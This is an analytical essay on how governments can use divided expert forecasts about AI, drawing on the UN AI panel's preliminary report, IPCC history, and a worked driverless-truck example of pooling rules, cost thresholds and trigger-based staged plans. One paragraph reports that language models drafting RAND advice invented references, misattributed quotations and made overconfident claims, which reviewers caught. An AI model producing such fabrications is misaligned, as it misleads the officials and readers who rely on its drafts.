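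The panel finished its first text within about three months of its first meeting. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements, although the resolution doesn't mention disagreement. The members present their findings as a "broad consensus" that none of them has to endorse in full. They don't define the term, so it could cover both a claim that 39 of the 40 members accept and one that 27 accept.

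Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this smooths over disagreement, which is normal among 40 experts from different disciplines and regions. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its procedure for minority positions, and to present competing views together with the basis for each. (Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

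The criticism is fair, but the AI panel still has time to respond, because its first comprehensive report isn't due until 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The United Nations does not review or approve the panel's findings, so members can print a minority's forecast next to the majority's without UN approval. The IPCC has less freedom, because governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

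A government that reads both reports shouldn't treat them as two independent opinions. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the panel behind the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers on the first and are members of that panel.

The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that in September 2026 Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", on which they still disagree. Nearly every forecast of deployment in 2035 is extrapolation of this kind, so a report limited to what all its writers accept would give a minister little information about that year.

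### Should anyone combine divided opinions?

In climate science, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) warned in *The Limits of Consensus* that the search for agreement can leave out the most important uncertainties. Their main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to agree on a figure. The IPCC disclosed the omission in the text, but a planner who saw only the numbers could easily mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case.

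The equivalent for AI would be a forecast that left out the possibility of AI speeding up AI research because its writers couldn't agree on how likely it was. Bengio and colleagues avoid this mistake by including that possibility as one of their three paths.

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, David Keith (1996) objected to combining the forecasts of experts who disagree about the underlying science. He pointed out that the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is correct. Granger Morgan (2014) argued similarly in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* that if experts have different models of how the world works, an analyst should usually work through the decision with each expert's forecast separately and see whether the result changes.

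On the panel of ten truck experts, eight put the chance that driverless trucks will be widely used by 2030 at 5%, and two put it at 70%. The eight might expect the trucks to spread slowly, as electric motors did in factories, while the two might expect them to spread quickly, as software does. The mean forecast is 18%, which fits neither view.

Averaging can do more damage when the forecast is a quantity. Suppose eight of ten experts think driverless trucks will need no new transfer depots by 2030, and the other two think they will need 100. If a state builds 20 depots, the average of the ten forecasts, it will have 20 it doesn't need if the majority is right and 80 too few if the minority is right. An official who saw the two forecasts separately might instead buy land for 100 depots and build none until companies ordered driverless trucks.

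The main reply to Keith and Morgan is that somebody always combines the forecasts eventually. An official with ten forecasts must still decide whether to pay for preparation, and that decision treats the probability as above or below some level. Without a formula, the official may go with the majority, follow the most famous expert or pick the forecast that suits the budget. Others can check and criticize a published formula, but not a judgment the official makes privately.

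This reply shows that anyone making a decision has to combine the forecasts, but not that the writers of a report should do it in advance for every reader. Readers face different decisions, and for many of them the disagreement won't matter. An experiment could also test whether officials really do worse with a list, by giving half of them only the separate forecasts and the other half a pooled figure as well.

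Writers can satisfy both sides by publishing each forecast with the model behind it, followed by a pooled figure and the rule that produced it. Such a list would be more useful if it followed the advice of Sarma and colleagues, in the RAND report on AGI forecasting, to tell decision-makers whether experts differ about facts, theoretical models or values. Averaging makes some sense when experts differ about facts or models but none when they differ about values, because a majority's preferences aren't evidence about when trucks will be driverless.

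### A decision that turns on 12.5%

Suppose preparing for driverless trucks costs a state 1 unit, and being unprepared when they come into wide use costs it 8. If preparation prevents the whole loss, and $p$ is the probability of wide use by 2030, preparing is cheaper on average when

$$8p>1,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{1}{8}=12.5\% .$$

A state that uses the ten experts' mean of 18% should therefore prepare, because waiting has an expected cost of 1.44. A state that uses the median (5%) or the log-odds pool (10%) should wait, because the expected cost of waiting is then 0.40 or 0.80, respectively. All three calculations use the same ten answers and the same costs, so the decisions differ only because of the pooling rule.

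The choice of pooling rule makes no difference if the stakes are much higher or lower. If the loss from being unprepared were 25, the threshold would be 4% and the state should prepare under all three rules. If the loss were 5, the threshold would be 20% and the state should wait under all three. Officials can therefore work out their threshold first, and they need to debate the pooling rule only if that threshold falls between the lowest and highest pooled values.

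In this example it does, but the argument can take a more useful form than a choice between formulas. Let $w$ be the probability that the two dissenters have the better model of how trucks spread. Preparing is worthwhile if

$$0.70\,w+0.05\,(1-w)>0.125,\qquad\text{that is, if } w>11.5\% .$$

The state can act without believing the dissenters, as long as it gives their model a better than one in nine chance of being right. This also answers Keith's objection, because $w$ doesn't have to equal the dissenters' share of the panel. An official who thinks their evidence is poor might set $w$ at 5% and wait, while one who learns the dissenters have seen confidential truck orders might set it at 50%.

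The threshold is low because waiting by mistake does much more damage than preparing by mistake. If the majority's 5% is correct, a state that prepares spends 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.4, so it wastes 0.6 on average. If the dissenters' 70% is correct, a state that waits loses 4.6 units more on average than if it had prepared.

### Scenarios and triggers

RAND's advice starts from the same imbalance. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date. In their view, a scenario deserves a plan if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and needs preparation that nobody has done, even if it is unlikely. They warn planners against preferring comfortable futures, and suggest that plans for a hard scenario are often useful in easier ones.

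They also want governments to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. Two of their triggers are an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, and AI taking over more than half of AI research. If either happens, anyone who planned for slow progress should revise the plan. They think governments can adjust workforce policy in response to observed changes in the labour market, such as displaced workers.

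A trigger can make the choice of pooling rule unimportant. Suppose the state can spend 0.2 units now on designing a retraining scheme and the other 0.8 only if it sees a signal, such as insurers offering ordinary cover for driverless trucks. If wide use is coming, the signal appears in time 90% of the time. If it isn't, there is a false alarm 10% of the time. The expected cost of this staged plan is

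$$0.2+0.8\,\bigl[0.9p+0.1(1-p)\bigr]+8\,(0.1p)=0.28+1.44p .$$

| Chance of wide use by 2030 | Wait | Prepare now | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the median and each of the eight) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 10% (log-odds pool) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 18% (mean) | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 70% (each of the two) | 5.60 | 1.00 | 1.29 |

The staged plan is the cheapest whether the combined forecast is 5%, 10% or 18%, so the state can adopt it without settling how to combine the experts' forecasts. Even the eight sceptics should slightly prefer it to waiting. The two dissenters would rather prepare at once, but for them the staged plan is still far better than doing nothing.

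The staged plan depends on an early signal. If the signal appeared in time only half the time, the plan would cost 0.50 at the median probability of 5% and 1.06 at the mean of 18%. Waiting would then cost least at the median, and preparing at once would cost least at the mean, so the choice of pooling rule would again affect the decision. To catch the signal in time, Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators continuously, because annual assessments would be too slow if AI advanced quickly. They also accept that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the investments they propose wouldn't mature in time to help.

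They also recommend asking experts conditional questions. A government learns little about what to do from a forecast that some event has a 20% chance unless it also knows how its own actions would change that chance. The truck panel could give one forecast for a state that licenses driverless trucks next year and another for a state that doesn't.

Language models wrote drafts of this advice for RAND. Human reviewers found invented references, misattributed quotations and overconfident claims in the drafts, and checked every citation before publication. Sarma and colleagues saw no sign that the models' errors favoured one conclusion, but they acknowledge that the models might share blind spots. Readers can test the case for triggers with their own numbers, as above. It is harder for them to notice what the models may have left out, because checking a draft's citations doesn't reveal missing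 ones.

### Alarm, harm and the slow minority

A low threshold could let any minority with an alarming forecast claim public money. If a group puts the loss from being unprepared at 8,000 units instead of 8, the threshold falls from 12.5% to 0.0125%, and few officials could confidently put the probability below that. The group can lower the threshold by describing a worse disaster, without offering better evidence, and rival groups can do the same. As Bengio said of loud warnings about AI, "someone else can also shout very loudly".

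One safeguard is to have different people estimate the probability and the loss. Truck experts can forecast when the trucks will arrive, but a state's own economists can better estimate what unemployed drivers would cost it. A minority should also have to name something it expects to happen soon that the majority doesn't, so that its claim on the budget can shrink if it is wrong.

Passing the threshold isn't enough to justify the spending either, because governments can't pay for everything that is worth more than it costs. At a probability of 18%, each unit spent preparing for driverless trucks prevents an expected loss of 1.44. If each unit spent repairing bridges prevents a loss of 2, the bridges should come first. This comparison limits the influence of alarming minority forecasts more effectively than a rule that ignores them, and it applies equally to projects that a majority supports.

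Preparation can also do harm, as Hinton's advice about radiology could have done. A state that persuaded drivers to leave trucking too early might cause a shortage of them. Let $h$ be the extra harm from preparing for something that doesn't happen. Preparing is then worthwhile only if

$$8p>1+h\,(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, if } p>\frac{1+h}{8+h} .$$

With $h=1$, the threshold rises from 12.5% to 22%, so a state that uses the mean of 18% should wait. An $h$ just over 0.5 is enough to reverse the decision.

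Preparing for an event can also do harm by making the event more likely. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI and may speed up its development. Similarly, a state that built depots in case driverless trucks arrived early would make an early arrival easier. That might be welcome in freight, but a government worried about a dangerous use of AI wouldn't want its precautions to make that use more likely.

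These are good reasons to count the harm of acting too early and to choose measures that a state can reverse. If the trucks arrive late, evening courses for drivers who keep their jobs do little damage, but paying drivers to quit could do a lot. These reasons don't justify leaving out the minority's forecast, because waiting can also do harm, and a state can tell which harm is worse only by comparing them.

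The same reasoning should also apply when the dissenters expect slow progress. Suppose that on another panel eight experts put the chance that driverless trucks will be in wide use by 2035 at 95%, two put it at 30%, and a state is considering closing its truck-driving schools. Keeping them open costs 1 unit, and a shortage of drivers would cost 8 if the trucks weren't in wide use by then. The mean chance of that is again 18%, above the threshold of 12.5%, so the state should keep the schools open even though every expert in the majority is nearly certain they will be unnecessary.

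Advice on AI doesn't always treat the two kinds of minority equally. Sarma and colleagues consider a long stagnation plausible, perhaps because of a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash. They think it would substantially change the strategic situation, but they don't develop the scenario in detail. A government that follows their advice should also plan for stagnation, with a separate trigger for that plan, such as two years in which driverless truck companies open no new routes.
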